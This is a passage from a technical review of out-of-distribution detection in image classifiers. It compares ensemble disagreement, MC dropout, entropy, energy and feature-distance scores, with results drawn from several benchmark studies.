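If two detectors assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 to the correct label, the log loss of their averaged prediction is 0.60, which is lower than the 0.86 average of their separate losses. The inequality covers only this comparison between the ensemble's log loss and the average log loss of its members. It does not guarantee that the ensemble will have a higher AUROC or beat its best member.

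If averaging helps by cancelling errors, it should help with any reasonable score, including one like energy that isn't based on class probabilities. Consistent with this, averaging energy over the five networks raised AUROC from 0.886 to 0.902. The networks still need to differ, because identical detectors would make identical errors, but the detector doesn't use their disagreement as a sign that an input is out-of-distribution. A single-network method could gain in the same way if its predictions have different errors, even if their spread is useless as a score.

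These results come from one architecture and one ensemble of five, so they give no estimate of how much the ensemble's scores would vary across training runs.

### Diversity or accuracy

An ensemble also classifies more accurately than its members. The ImageNet-200 ensemble misclassified 16.3% of ID test images, compared with 19.0% for an average member. A more accurate single network might therefore have detected OOD images just as well. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar argument.

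They measure disagreement by the sum of the class variances, which fits into an exact decomposition:

$$1-\sum_k \bar p_k^{\,2} \;=\; \sum_k \mathrm{Var}_m(p_{m,k}) \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\Big(1-\sum_k p_{m,k}^2\Big)$$

The left side is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, and the last term is the average uncertainty of the members. In case B, the left side is 0.50, of which 0.48 is disagreement and 0.02 is average uncertainty.

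Abe and colleagues applied this to ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members. The variance was higher on shifted images than on ordinary test images, as is usually expected. But when they compared images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, the difference shrank to a few percentage points at most, and in some cases was not statistically significant. The extra disagreement on shifted images came with extra uncertainty in each member, and a single network can also express that uncertainty.

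They explain what disagreement measures using the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. The members' average Brier score minus the ensemble's equals the sum of the class variances. In case B, the members' scores average 0.98 and the ensemble's is 0.50, so the difference is again 0.48. Variance therefore measures how much averaging improves the prediction for that image.

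Abe and colleagues then asked whether a larger network improves on the same images as an ensemble does. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that had almost the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way. Both improved on a single ResNet-18, and their improvements on individual images had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.77 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as one would expect between two ensembles of equal performance. A larger network thus tends to improve predictions on the images where the ensemble's members disagree.

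One study tested whether ensembles lose less accuracy under shift than single networks do. Among 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet, accuracy on ordinary images predicted accuracy on shifted ones. Deep ensembles, MC dropout, BatchEnsemble and MIMO followed the same trend.

All of these shifts keep the labels valid, since the images are either new photographs of the same classes or corrupted versions of old ones. The variance finding alone would therefore be weak evidence about new classes. But the ImageNet-200 plots show much the same pattern with MI on images of new classes, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to one measure or one kind of shift.

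The two papers differ on why ensembles help. Xia and Bouganis credit the averaging of detection errors, while Abe and colleagues think a well-chosen larger network would give the same benefit. Both could be right, because a larger network may remove the same errors by other means. To settle this, someone would have to take a single network that matches the ensemble's accuracy and test it on the same sets of new classes. The ImageNet-200 experiment did not include such a network. On either account, disagreement between ensemble members adds almost nothing as a score once the members' own uncertainty is known.

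Abe and colleagues also give an example in which exact Bayesian inference produces higher variance on OOD inputs, even after they account for noise in the data. The shortcoming they find in trained ensembles of neural networks therefore does not follow from the formula for variance.

### MI and average entropy rank images alike

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, 2024) tested 19 ways of estimating uncertainty, 18 of them on ImageNet. Twelve of the 19 produce a distribution over predictions, so their uncertainty can be split into average entropy and mutual information (MI). If these two measured aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, an image could easily score high on one and low on the other.

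In practice, the two were strongly correlated. On ImageNet, their rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods, including deep ensembles, MC dropout and shallow ensembles (several heads on one shared network). On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve.

Some correlation is legitimate, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet's training data and a network should therefore also have learned less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. That estimate is rough because it uses a different decomposition of uncertainty, but the correlation of 0.78 is far above it. They also constructed a pair of scores with a correlation of only 0.15, using an ordinary network's uncertainty and the Mahalanobis distance of its features.

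MI and average entropy can be highly correlated even though the ceiling forces MI down when average entropy is very high, probably because few ordinary photographs get nearly flat predictions. For most of them, both quantities are close to zero and increase as the prediction becomes less certain. Many OOD images lie in the high-entropy range where the ceiling takes effect.

The benchmark tested how well methods separated clean ImageNet images from copies corrupted enough to lower accuracy by 27%. The shallow ensemble came second of the 18 methods, followed by the deep ensemble and MC dropout. All three beat an ordinary network. The result favours using several heads on one network, but it does not support using disagreement as the score. Mucsányi and colleagues tried 14 ways of turning each method's predictions into a score and reported the best one, which often did not measure disagreement.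 When they used the standard split into average entropy and MI, the shallow ensemble did no better than the ordinary network. Picking the best of 14 scores also gives these methods more chances to score well than a method with a single score.

On nine of the benchmark's 13 tasks, the methods ranked very differently on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a rank correlation below 0.5. This is a reason for caution about much of the evidence for methods that draw several predictions from one network, since many of them have their best results on CIFAR-10 or even simpler images.

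### MC dropout against ensembles

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared MC dropout with deep ensembles and with three designs that train several predictors in one network. They also included stochastic variational inference, which learns a Gaussian distribution for every weight during training. All the networks trained on CIFAR-10 were ResNet-18s, and each result is an average over ten runs. The deep ensemble had five members, the three single-network designs each made four predictions, and MC dropout and variational inference each made ten.

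The table gives AUROC for two measures of spread. The generalized Hartley measure takes the lowest and highest probability that any prediction gives each class, and quantifies how much the class probabilities can vary within those ranges. With two classes, it equals the highest probability minus the lowest for either class.

| Method | House numbers, MI | House numbers, Hartley | Clothing, MI | Clothing, Hartley |
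|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.782 | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.897 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 0.756 | 0.819 | 0.868 | 0.882 |
| Masksembles | 0.794 | 0.846 | 0.893 | 0.906 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.789 | 0.844 | 0.874 | 0.887 |
| Variational inference | 0.744 | 0.822 | 0.827 | 0.851 |
| MC dropout | 0.729 | 0.807 | 0.837 | 0.858 |

MC dropout trailed all four ensembles in every column, despite making at least twice as many predictions. The gap was wider for networks trained to recognise six types of ship. MC dropout's MI reached an AUROC of 0.832 on ship photographs from other collections, while the ensembles' MI reached between 0.907 and 0.935.

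The joint designs performed similarly to the deep ensemble, and sometimes better, but their ranking varied across tests. Packed-Ensembles was the weakest of the four ensembles on both CIFAR-10 tests and the strongest on the ship photographs. It had matched the deep ensemble on house numbers in the comparison by Laurent and colleagues.

Changing the measure could matter more than changing the method. On house numbers, MC dropout scored with the Hartley measure had a higher AUROC than the deep ensemble scored with MI. A plausible reason is that MI gives little weight to disagreement between flat predictions. In the earlier four-class example, (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and its reverse have about a sixth of the MI of case B. Their spread measured by the Wasserstein distance, which also beat MI in all the CIFAR-10 and ship tests, is about two fifths of case B's (0.40 against 0.98).

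MI's poor results on ImageNet therefore do not rule out every measure of spread. The Hartley measure is hard to try there because it requires a calculation over every subset of the classes. Ten classes have 1,024 subsets, while ImageNet's 1,000 classes have about 10^301. How far MI trails the Hartley measure also depends on the training data. For networks trained on house numbers, the two measures' average AUROCs differed by at most about 0.004 on each OOD set.

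Wang and colleagues aimed to compare measures rather than models. They found that MC dropout's spread was less useful than an ensemble's, but they did not include the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of an ordinary network, so their results do not show whether either spread was better than MSP.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) compared MC dropout with ordinary inference. They trained convolutional networks from scratch and fine-tuned vision transformers, and ran 50 dropout passes per image. Their measure, AUGRC, is how often the system accepts an input that it gets wrong, averaged over all thresholds. An accepted OOD image counts as wrong, and lower values are better.

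The benefit of MC dropout grew with the number of training classes. For models trained on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), the best result with MC dropout beat the best result without it on one of eight OOD sets. This rose to four of eight for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and all eight for Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). Even on Tiny ImageNet, MC dropout reduced AUGRC by only about 1% to 3%.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the epistemic uncertainty captured by MC dropout is a more robust signal on complex tasks. Their results do not establish this, because they do not list mutual information among their scores. They applied scores such as MSP and energy to dropout predictions, so the gain may come from averaging those predictions. Each figure is also the best result across several training methods and scores, and the best training method often differs between the two columns. CIFAR-10 and Tiny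 ImageNet differ in more than the number of classes. Training on 10, 50 and 200 classes of the same dataset would isolate the effect of class count.

### Small training sets

Disagreement should be most informative when there are few training examples, because many different functions then fit the data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) tested this with networks that learn a Gaussian distribution for each weight. For every input, they drew 500 sets of weights and compared the resulting predictions. They trained small networks on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 handwritten digits, and an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.

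The next table lists their averages over four OOD sets with the other comparisons that report AUROC for MI. The networks and OOD inputs differ between studies, so values are comparable only within one study, for the same training set and OOD inputs.

| Study | Source of the predictions | Training set | OOD inputs | MI | Total entropy | Ordinary network, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Bouganis | Five ResNet-50s | ImageNet-200 | Near ImageNet classes | 0.779 | 0.797 | 0.782 |
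| Xia and Bouganis | Five ResNet-50s | ImageNet-200 | iNaturalist | 0.820 | 0.911 | 0.896 |
| Xia and Bouganis | Five ResNet-50s | ImageNet-200 | Mean of nine sets | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.860 |
| Wang and colleagues | Five ResNet-18s | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.782 | not reported | not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | MC dropout, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.729 | not reported | not reported |
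| Raina and Schmah | Bayesian LeNet-5 | 500 digits | Mean of four sets | 0.867 | 0.858 | 0.468 |
| Raina and Schmah | Bayesian LeNet-5 | 1,000 digits | Mean of four sets | 0.904 | 0.918 | 0.733 |
| Raina and Schmah | Bayesian LeNet-5 | 5,000 digits | Mean of four sets | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.794 |
| Raina and Schmah | Bayesian ResNet-18 | 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | Mean of four sets | 0.687 | 0.912 | 0.905 |

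On digits, MI was far better than the entropy of an ordinary network, but the comparison overstates its advantage because the ordinary networks were poor. Trained on 500 digits, they classified 84% of test digits correctly, against 93% for the Bayesian network. Their AUROC on characters from other alphabets was 0.145 with 500 training digits, 0.858 with 1,000 and 0.717 with 5,000, which is too erratic for a dependable baseline.

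Total entropy, computed from the same 500 predictions, gave nearly the same improvement. MI had a higher average only for the smallest training set, and only because of Japanese characters, where it scored 0.861 and total entropy scored 0.753. Total entropy was better on the other three OOD sets. MI's lead with the smallest training set may mean that disagreement helps most when data are scarce, but the evidence comes from one OOD set.

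On CIFAR-10, MI was the only score that failed. For images of textures, its AUROC was 0.564, compared with 0.969 for total entropy. An MI threshold that caught 95% of the textures also flagged 55% of the ID photographs, so nearly all the textures showed more disagreement than the 45% of ID photographs with the least disagreement. For the AUROC to be as low as 0.564, the textures must also have shown less disagreement than most of the remaining ID photographs. Since their total entropy was high and their MI was middling, the individual predictions must have been uncertain, which is when the ceiling holds MI down.

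Raina and Schmah suspect that the prior explains the difference between the digit and CIFAR-10 results. The digit networks used a mixture of two Gaussians, while the CIFAR-10 network used a single Gaussian for each weight, based on pretrained values. This explanation would fit the theoretical result that uncertainty away from the data depends on the prior. But the architecture, the images and the use of pretraining also differed, so we cannot tell which difference was responsible. Training the same network on the same photographs with both priors would be more informative.

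Averaging again worked better than measuring spread. Raina and Schmah averaged the logits over the 500 samples and used the largest averaged logit as the score. Its AUROC was 0.935 with 1,000 digits and 0.926 on CIFAR-10, higher than MI and total entropy in both cases.

### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty and feature distance

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), by Mukhoti and colleagues, also works with one network, no outliers and no ensemble, but it does without multiple predictions altogether. It asks whether the network's features for an input resemble the features of the training data. After training, it fits a Gaussian distribution to the features $\varphi$ of each class and uses the resulting density as the score:

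$$q(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \pi_c\,\mathcal{N}\big(\varphi(x);\,\mu_c,\Sigma_c\big)$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of training examples in class $c$, and $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the mean and covariance of its features. A low density marks an input as OOD. The entropy of the ordinary softmax output separately measures ambiguity.

An example with one feature shows how density differs from confidence. Suppose the features of two equally common classes are centred on −2 and 2, with a variance of 1. An input at 0 lies between the classes, so its top probability is 0.5, but its density is 0.054, about a quarter of the density at a class centre. An input at 10 has a top probability of almost exactly 1, but its density is about $2.5\times10^{-15}$. A detector that looks for low confidence would therefore flag the input at 0 first, while one that looks for low density would flag the input at 10 first.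 Density can thus still detect inputs far from the data, where several ReLU networks can be certain of the same class.

This works only if unfamiliar inputs get features unlike those of the training data. A classifier can discard information that doesn't help separate the training classes, so it may give an airplane the same features as a truck. DDU tries to prevent this with spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. Combined with connections that let the input bypass some layers, this makes the network more likely to give different inputs different features. It doesn't guarantee that, and distance in feature space also fails in other ways.

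Fitting the Gaussians is also harder with many classes. A ResNet-50's final feature vector has 2,048 dimensions, so the covariance matrix for one class has about 2.1 million distinct entries. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training images per class, too few to estimate such a matrix without further assumptions. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier recall that the Mahalanobis distance, which uses similar Gaussians, had numerical problems with 1,000 classes.

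DDU came last in the benchmark of Mucsányi and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.675 on corrupted ImageNet images. The Mahalanobis distance came first, but it was the only method whose training included distinguishing clean images from images corrupted at the tested severity. Its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity. The two results are therefore weak evidence of how well feature-density methods work in general. They are also weak evidence of how well these methods detect new classes, since corrupted photographs keep their labels.

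Direct comparisons with MC dropout have given mixed results. On one OOD set in Anumasa and colleagues' satellite-image experiments, the Mahalanobis distance performed better than MC dropout with the spiking transformer but worse with the spiking ResNet-19.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier offer neural collapse as a reason why the network matters so much. Long training can push the features of each class into a tight cluster and spread the cluster centres evenly. Their convolutional network for Tiny ImageNet came close to this pattern, and scores based on class centres or neighbouring training examples were among the best for that network. Their fine-tuned vision transformers showed less collapse, and the leading scores for them used gradients or measured how well a low-dimensional model could reconstruct the features.

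A distance-based score can also achieve much of the Bayesian networks' gain on small training sets. Raina and Schmah scored inputs to an ordinary network by the distance of their logits from those of nearby training examples, adjusted for how clearly one class was closest. With 1,000 training digits, this score reached an average AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.733 for the same network's entropy and 0.904 for MI. It thus achieved about four fifths of MI's improvement over entropy with one forward pass through one network, while MI used 500 sampled sets of weights. On CIFAR-10 it reached 0.903, far above MI's 0.687 but no better than plain entropy.

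## Tests built to make disagreement fail

Most of the benchmarks so far use existing image collections as their OOD sets. Other experiments choose the training classes or the OOD inputs to exploit a suspected weakness, which makes it easier to see why a detector fails. Many of these experiments test detectors that score a single prediction or a feature distance, so their results may not apply to disagreement.

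Li and colleagues make the broadest challenge. They distinguish label uncertainty (which known class fits the input) from OOD uncertainty (whether the input comes from the training distribution at all). A classifier learns only what separates its own classes. It can therefore label an unfamiliar kind of input with high confidence, or split its probability between two labels for a familiar one. They conclude that better scores cannot fix the problem, because label uncertainty is the wrong quantity to measure.

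### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to separate cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It confidently labelled the dogs as trucks, with almost the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks. They infer that no uncertainty-based method could tell the dogs from the trucks. This is true of methods that use that network's confidence scores, but not necessarily of methods that measure disagreement between networks. If three of five equally confident networks chose "truck" and two chose "car", mutual information (MI) could reach 0.97 bits. Li and colleagues used only one network, so their test doesn't show whether others would also label the dogs as trucks.

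In a test more relevant to single-network methods, a ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Several heads on this network would have the same difficulty, however varied they were, because they would all receive these overlapping features.

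A distance score can also perform poorly when the features contain information that would separate ID from OOD inputs. To estimate how much of this information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from both ID and OOD features, an advantage no ordinary detector has. They tested it on ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from related collections whose classes do not overlap with the 1,000 training classes. Even with features from a very large transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than 0.05 below 1. They call this gap irreducible, which is too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot. Still, the best existing score did worse than the oracle on every model.

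Part of the difficulty is knowing which features matter. When the researchers used OOD data to choose how many of the main directions of variation to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist.

Even a perfect model of the training data would not solve this. In a one-dimensional example from the same paper, ID inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. Scoring by the true training density gives −2 and 2 the same score, although almost all OOD inputs are above 0. The AUROC is 0.855 with this score and 0.921 with the input's own value as the score, but without OOD examples nobody would know that higher values are more likely to be OOD.

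Better features do help. On ImageNet-OOD, maximum softmax probability (MSP) at the 95% setting accepted 83% of OOD images with a ResNet-18 and 56% with the large transformer. Adding an explicit "unknown" class helped only with outliers like those in training. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unknown class, classified bottles and cans as unknown but not hamsters and mice.

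### Whether more data removes the signal

Li and colleagues extend their objection to Bayesian methods and deep ensembles. They argue that with unlimited ID data, the posterior over the weights would collapse to a point and epistemic uncertainty would disappear. An airplane would still be OOD for a cat-dog classifier, so they conclude that epistemic uncertainty is different from being OOD.

One experiment fits a Laplace approximation to a single linear layer that classifies airplanes, dogs and trucks from the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and out-of-distribution detection worsened, approaching the performance of a single fitted model. The plotted results use maximum softmax probability (MSP), which does not isolate disagreement, and the experiment has no deep ensemble.

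The distinction is sound, but MI can shrink without getting worse as a detector, as it did in Kirsch's wide networks. In the approximation by Jain and Bates, MI is proportional to $1/n$ for $n$ training examples. If $n$ grows a hundredfold, an OOD input's MI might fall from 0.02 to 0.0002 bits and an ID input's from 0.005 to 0.00005, so the OOD input still scores four times as high. The MSP of the averaged prediction is not guaranteed to preserve this ranking, because it also includes the uncertainty of each prediction, which need not shrink.

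The posterior also collapses only if the ID data determine every weight. In the earlier model $f(x) = w_1 + w_2x$, examples at $x=0$ leave $w_2$ undetermined no matter how many there are, so the disagreement at $x=3$ never disappears. In the digit experiments of Raina and Schmah, MI detected OOD inputs better as the training set grew, contrary to the Laplace result.

### Confident agreement through a shared feature

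Disagreement cannot flag an input when the predictions are all wrong for the same reason. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini and colleagues trace this to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-based training to rely on the simplest feature that separates the classes. The network can ignore other features even when they are just as predictive. In their example, a classifier recognises an African crowned crane by one simple feature, presumably its spiky crest, and also labels a porcupine as a crane.

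Networks trained from different random starts can all learn the same simple feature. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, five of them give the porcupine probabilities of 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98 of being a crane. Their mutual information (MI) is about 0.004 bits, so the porcupine looks as familiar as a crane.

More predictions help only if some of them rely on a different feature from the rest. If 2% of trained networks do, a set of five has a 90% chance of including none of them, and a set of 100 has a 13% chance. Even when one network in 100 confidently predicts a different class from the other 99, which confidently agree, the mutual information (MI) is only 0.08 bits. Extra dropout passes are even less likely to help, because they all use features learned in one training run.

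Making the predictions more varied addresses the cause. The disagreement loss of Pagliardini and colleagues trains a second network to contradict the first about the porcupine, so the second has to recognise cranes by other features, such as the beak and the red throat pouch. This works only if the networks are free to learn different features. The researchers point out that a related method with a fixed shared encoder cannot recover a feature that the encoder has discarded. Last-layer ensembles have the same limit, so they may need better shared features before more varied heads can help.

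*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) also found that ensembles with more disagreement had lower average accuracy on ID data. On simple coloured shapes, giving the networks more images to disagree on led only about 1% to 7% more of them to stop relying on colour.

A misleading feature in the training data can also increase disagreement. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, grouped the handwritten digits 1 to 9 into three classes and trained ensembles of three networks. In some versions of the data, the colour of the whole image indicated the class, and in others a single coloured pixel did. The OOD inputs were images of zeros without the added colours.

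MI varied widely across the zeros for ensembles trained without colour cues. After training with a strong whole-image colour cue, each network classified most zeros with near certainty, but the networks predicted different classes, so MI was close to its maximum. The single-pixel cue had a weaker effect, and when every training image contained it, the networks began to agree again later in training. The plots cover only the 20% least confident predictions, so the pattern may be less pronounced across all the zeros.

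The zeros lacked the cue that the networks had learned to use, and nothing made the networks respond to its absence in the same way. A zero in the colour of one class would have that cue, so the networks would probably agree about it, but the experiment did not include coloured zeros. It does show that the same OOD images can produce very different amounts of disagreement depending on what was in the training data.

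### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar backgrounds

In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) tested what they call spurious OOD inputs, which contain a spurious feature but belong to none of the known classes. A spurious feature, such as water behind a waterbird, is correlated with a class in the training data but doesn't define it.

Their main test used Waterbirds, which contains images of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. The spurious OOD inputs were landscapes without birds, and the non-spurious ones were images of house numbers and two collections of other scenes. They varied how often each kind of bird appeared on its matching background and scored images by energy. Each cell gives AUROC followed by FPR@95, and the right-hand column averages the three non-spurious sets.

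| Birds on the matching background | Landscapes without birds | Non-spurious OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.885 / 60% | 0.928 / 19% |
| 70% | 0.810 / 74% | 0.925 / 37% |
| 90% | 0.798 / 74% | 0.868 / 51% |

Spurious correlation made detection worse on both kinds of input. But even at 50%, where the background contains no information about the bird, the detector accepted 60% of the empty landscapes, so much of the difficulty comes from their resemblance to the training images. The false positive rates on landscapes had standard deviations of about 12 points over four runs, so the size of the correlation's added effect is uncertain.

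None of the five scores in the study measured disagreement, but the study's label counts limit how much the classifiers could have disagreed. On average, they labelled 93.9% of water scenes as waterbirds. If each of five networks gives another label to 6.1% of the scenes, at most 31% of the scenes can get even one such label, so at least 69% get five identical labels. A detector that looks for differing labels would miss those scenes, though the networks' probabilities could still differ. The counts allow much more disagreement on land scenes, where only 80.7% got the expected label.

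Feature-based scores rejected nearly all non-spurious inputs. With 70% of birds on the matching background, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 0.8% of non-spurious inputs, compared with 48% for MSP. It still accepted 69% of landscapes, and MSP accepted 75%.

In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) used a ResNet-50 to compare 11 existing scores on five sets of spurious OOD inputs. They also introduced SPROD, which represents each class by the average features of several groups of training images. It forms these groups using the images that a simpler version misclassifies, such as waterbirds on land. An input's score is its distance to the nearest group average. The table gives AUROC.

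| Spurious OOD inputs | MSP | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes without birds | 0.623 | 0.902 | 0.986 | 0.988 |
| Bald men, for a hair-colour classifier | 0.460 | 0.578 | 0.545 | 0.616 |
| Car scenes without the cars | 0.385 | 0.918 | 0.911 | 0.974 |
| New animals on familiar backgrounds | 0.797 | 0.629 | 0.797 | 0.821 |
| Objects that accompany ImageNet classes | 0.831 | 0.584 | 0.774 | 0.853 |

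MSP did worse than chance on two of the sets, where the classifier tended to be more confident about a scene without a car than about the cars it had learned. The advantage of feature distances was largest with two training classes. With more classes it mostly disappeared, and the Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP.

These results support using better features to improve detection. Fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, possibly because it removed details that do not help to classify birds. Adding more predictions would help little if they all relied on the background. More varied predictions might help, since a network that relies on the bird's shape has no clear basis for labelling an empty landscape.

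All 12 scores in this study use one network's outputs, features or gradients, so neither study measured how much several predictions differ for a spurious OOD input. A direct test would be to train several networks on Waterbirds and compare MI with MSP on the same landscapes.

### False alarms on familiar inputs

Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, although each has only one official label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify these images and found that classifiers' predictions were much less certain for them than for other in-distribution images. Scores based on a single network's logits separated the multi-class images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

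Disagreement should have an advantage here, as with the digit that could be a 1 or a 7. But when a photograph shows a desk and a keyboard, each network may give most of its probability to one object instead of splitting it evenly. If two networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and two predict (0.1, 0.9), the MI is 0.53 bits. Mucsányi and colleagues found a strong correlation between MI and average entropy on ImageNet, which suggests that ambiguous photographs often have a raised MI too.

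When an image shows two familiar objects, predictions can disagree because two labels are correct. Making more predictions would measure this disagreement more accurately but wouldn't remove it, and making them more varied could make it worse. Better features may help a distance-based detector classify both objects as familiar, but they cannot determine which correct label is the official one. Training the classifier to give an image several labels would remove this artificial choice.

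Wrong labels in the training data cause a similar problem. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on them make low-confidence mistakes on ID inputs, and that these mistakes score in the same range as OOD inputs. Accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of about 0.71, so a training method that resists label noise can improve accuracy without restoring the separation between ID and OOD scores.

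Spurious features can also make rare ID inputs look OOD. A waterbird on land has the shape of one class and the background of the other, and Zohrabi and colleagues use a constructed example to show that a model can be less confident about such an input than about an OOD one. Networks trained to use different features would disagree about this bird, so the remedy for confident agreement could cause a false alarm.

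### Which outliers each score misses

Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Are All Outliers Alike?*, argue that a single score cannot detect every kind of outlier. They ask whether an input is far from the data or merely between classes, whether it is far from all the training data or only from particular classes, and whether it deviates in a direction in which the data normally vary. This gives five types:

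- inputs far from all the training data
- inputs within the overall range of the data but far from every class
- inputs close to the boundary between two classes
- inputs far from their nearest class along a direction in which that class varies widely
- inputs slightly displaced from their nearest class along a direction in which it hardly varies

One experiment tested four scores on two crescent-shaped classes in the plane, with three clusters of outliers. Cluster A was far from all the data, cluster B was far from the individual classes but not from the data as a whole, and cluster C was near the boundary.

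| Score | Clusters it failed to detect | Outliers caught when accepting 95% of ID inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance from the training data as a whole | B and C | 39% |
| MSP | A | 61% |
| Error in reconstructing the features from each class's main directions of variation | C | 81% |
| Mixed labels among the nearest training examples | A and B | 15% |

Combining all four caught 99.5%. None of them compares several predictions, and the taxonomy includes no obvious type of input that disagreement would be especially good at detecting. In cluster C, each prediction may be spread almost evenly across the classes, which keeps mutual information (MI) low. In cluster A, ReLU networks can all be certain of the same class, and in cluster B they can agree because the inputs lie clearly on one side of the boundary. The geometry doesn't require separate networks to disagree in any of these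 clusters, though they might.

The gains were smaller on photographs. In Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021), *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty*, a combined detector for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 caught 83% of house numbers, compared with 32% for MSP and 53% for the Mahalanobis distance. It caught 51% of images from four CIFAR-100 classes that resemble CIFAR-10 classes, such as roads and butterflies, compared with 38% for each of the other two scores. On a DenseNet, it caught 32% of the same images, slightly fewer than MSP. The detector learned its combination weights from a small sample of OOD inputs, although the paper reports similar results with attacked ID images instead.

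### Flagging mistakes instead of origins

Someone who uses a classifier may care more about whether an input's label is right than about where the input came from. Under semantic shift every label is wrong, so a detector of mistakes would also be useful for new classes, even if it could not establish their origin. This is a good reply to part of the argument by Li and colleagues. If a photograph of a desk and a keyboard is likely to get the wrong label, a person should check it, whether or not it is ID. However, disagreement still fails when the networks confidently agree on a wrong label. If they all label a dog "truck", the input is OOD and the label is wrong, but disagreement misses it whether the aim is to detect OOD inputs or mistakes.

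The aims also need different tests. The table shows how a perfect detector would handle three inputs to a cat-and-dog classifier.

| Test | Clean cat, labelled "dog" | Blurred cat, labelled "cat" | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID images against new classes | Accept | Not tested | Flag |
| Clean images against corrupted copies | Accept | Flag | Not tested |
| Right against wrong predictions on ID images | Flag | Not tested | Not tested |
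| Accepted errors on ID images and new classes | Flag | Not tested | Flag |

Xia and Bouganis used the test in the top row, which rewards identifying where an input came from. Mucsányi and colleagues used clean and corrupted copies, which rewards identifying a covariate shift even when the original label still applies. Kalita and Singh's main experiments rewarded finding mistakes. AUGRC, the measure used by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, counts accepted mistakes and accepted OOD inputs together. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) also assesses the two jointly.

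A detector that is ideal for separating correct predictions from wrong ones can look poor on a benchmark for OOD detection. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10 of 100 ID inputs, and a detector ranks these mistakes and all the OOD inputs above the 90 correct predictions. If the detector cannot tell ID mistakes from OOD inputs, a threshold that accepts 95 ID inputs will accept 5 of the mistakes and about half of the OOD inputs. FPR@95 is then about 50%, although AUROC is 0.95.

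The best measure of disagreement also depends on the aim. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), a system that withholds its least certain predictions should use a measure matched to how the task counts errors. Of three measures of epistemic uncertainty, MI most reliably separated CIFAR-10 from OOD datasets. A measure that is zero whenever the predictions share a top class gave a weaker signal. These results are consistent with entropy and energy outperforming MI elsewhere, because the comparison included only epistemic measures and the paper warns that the ranking can depend on the kind of shift.

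Finding mistakes is also not enough when some are far more serious than others. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a classifier of severity grades that mistook some grade 3 cases for grade 2 and others for grade 0, which the paper calls a catastrophic miss. MI was only slightly higher for the milder error (0.027 versus 0.024 bits or equivalent units), but a reviewer who started with the highest MI would still see that error first. The contributions of the individual classes to the uncertainty did differ between the two errors.

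## Evidence from regression, scientific data, text and monitoring

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers, where the confidence of a single prediction is an alternative to measuring disagreement between several. In regression, a single prediction is just a quantity, such as a pressure or a speed, with no confidence attached. An output of 4.2 doesn't show whether the input is familiar, so the spread of several predictions is a natural candidate for a warning sign.

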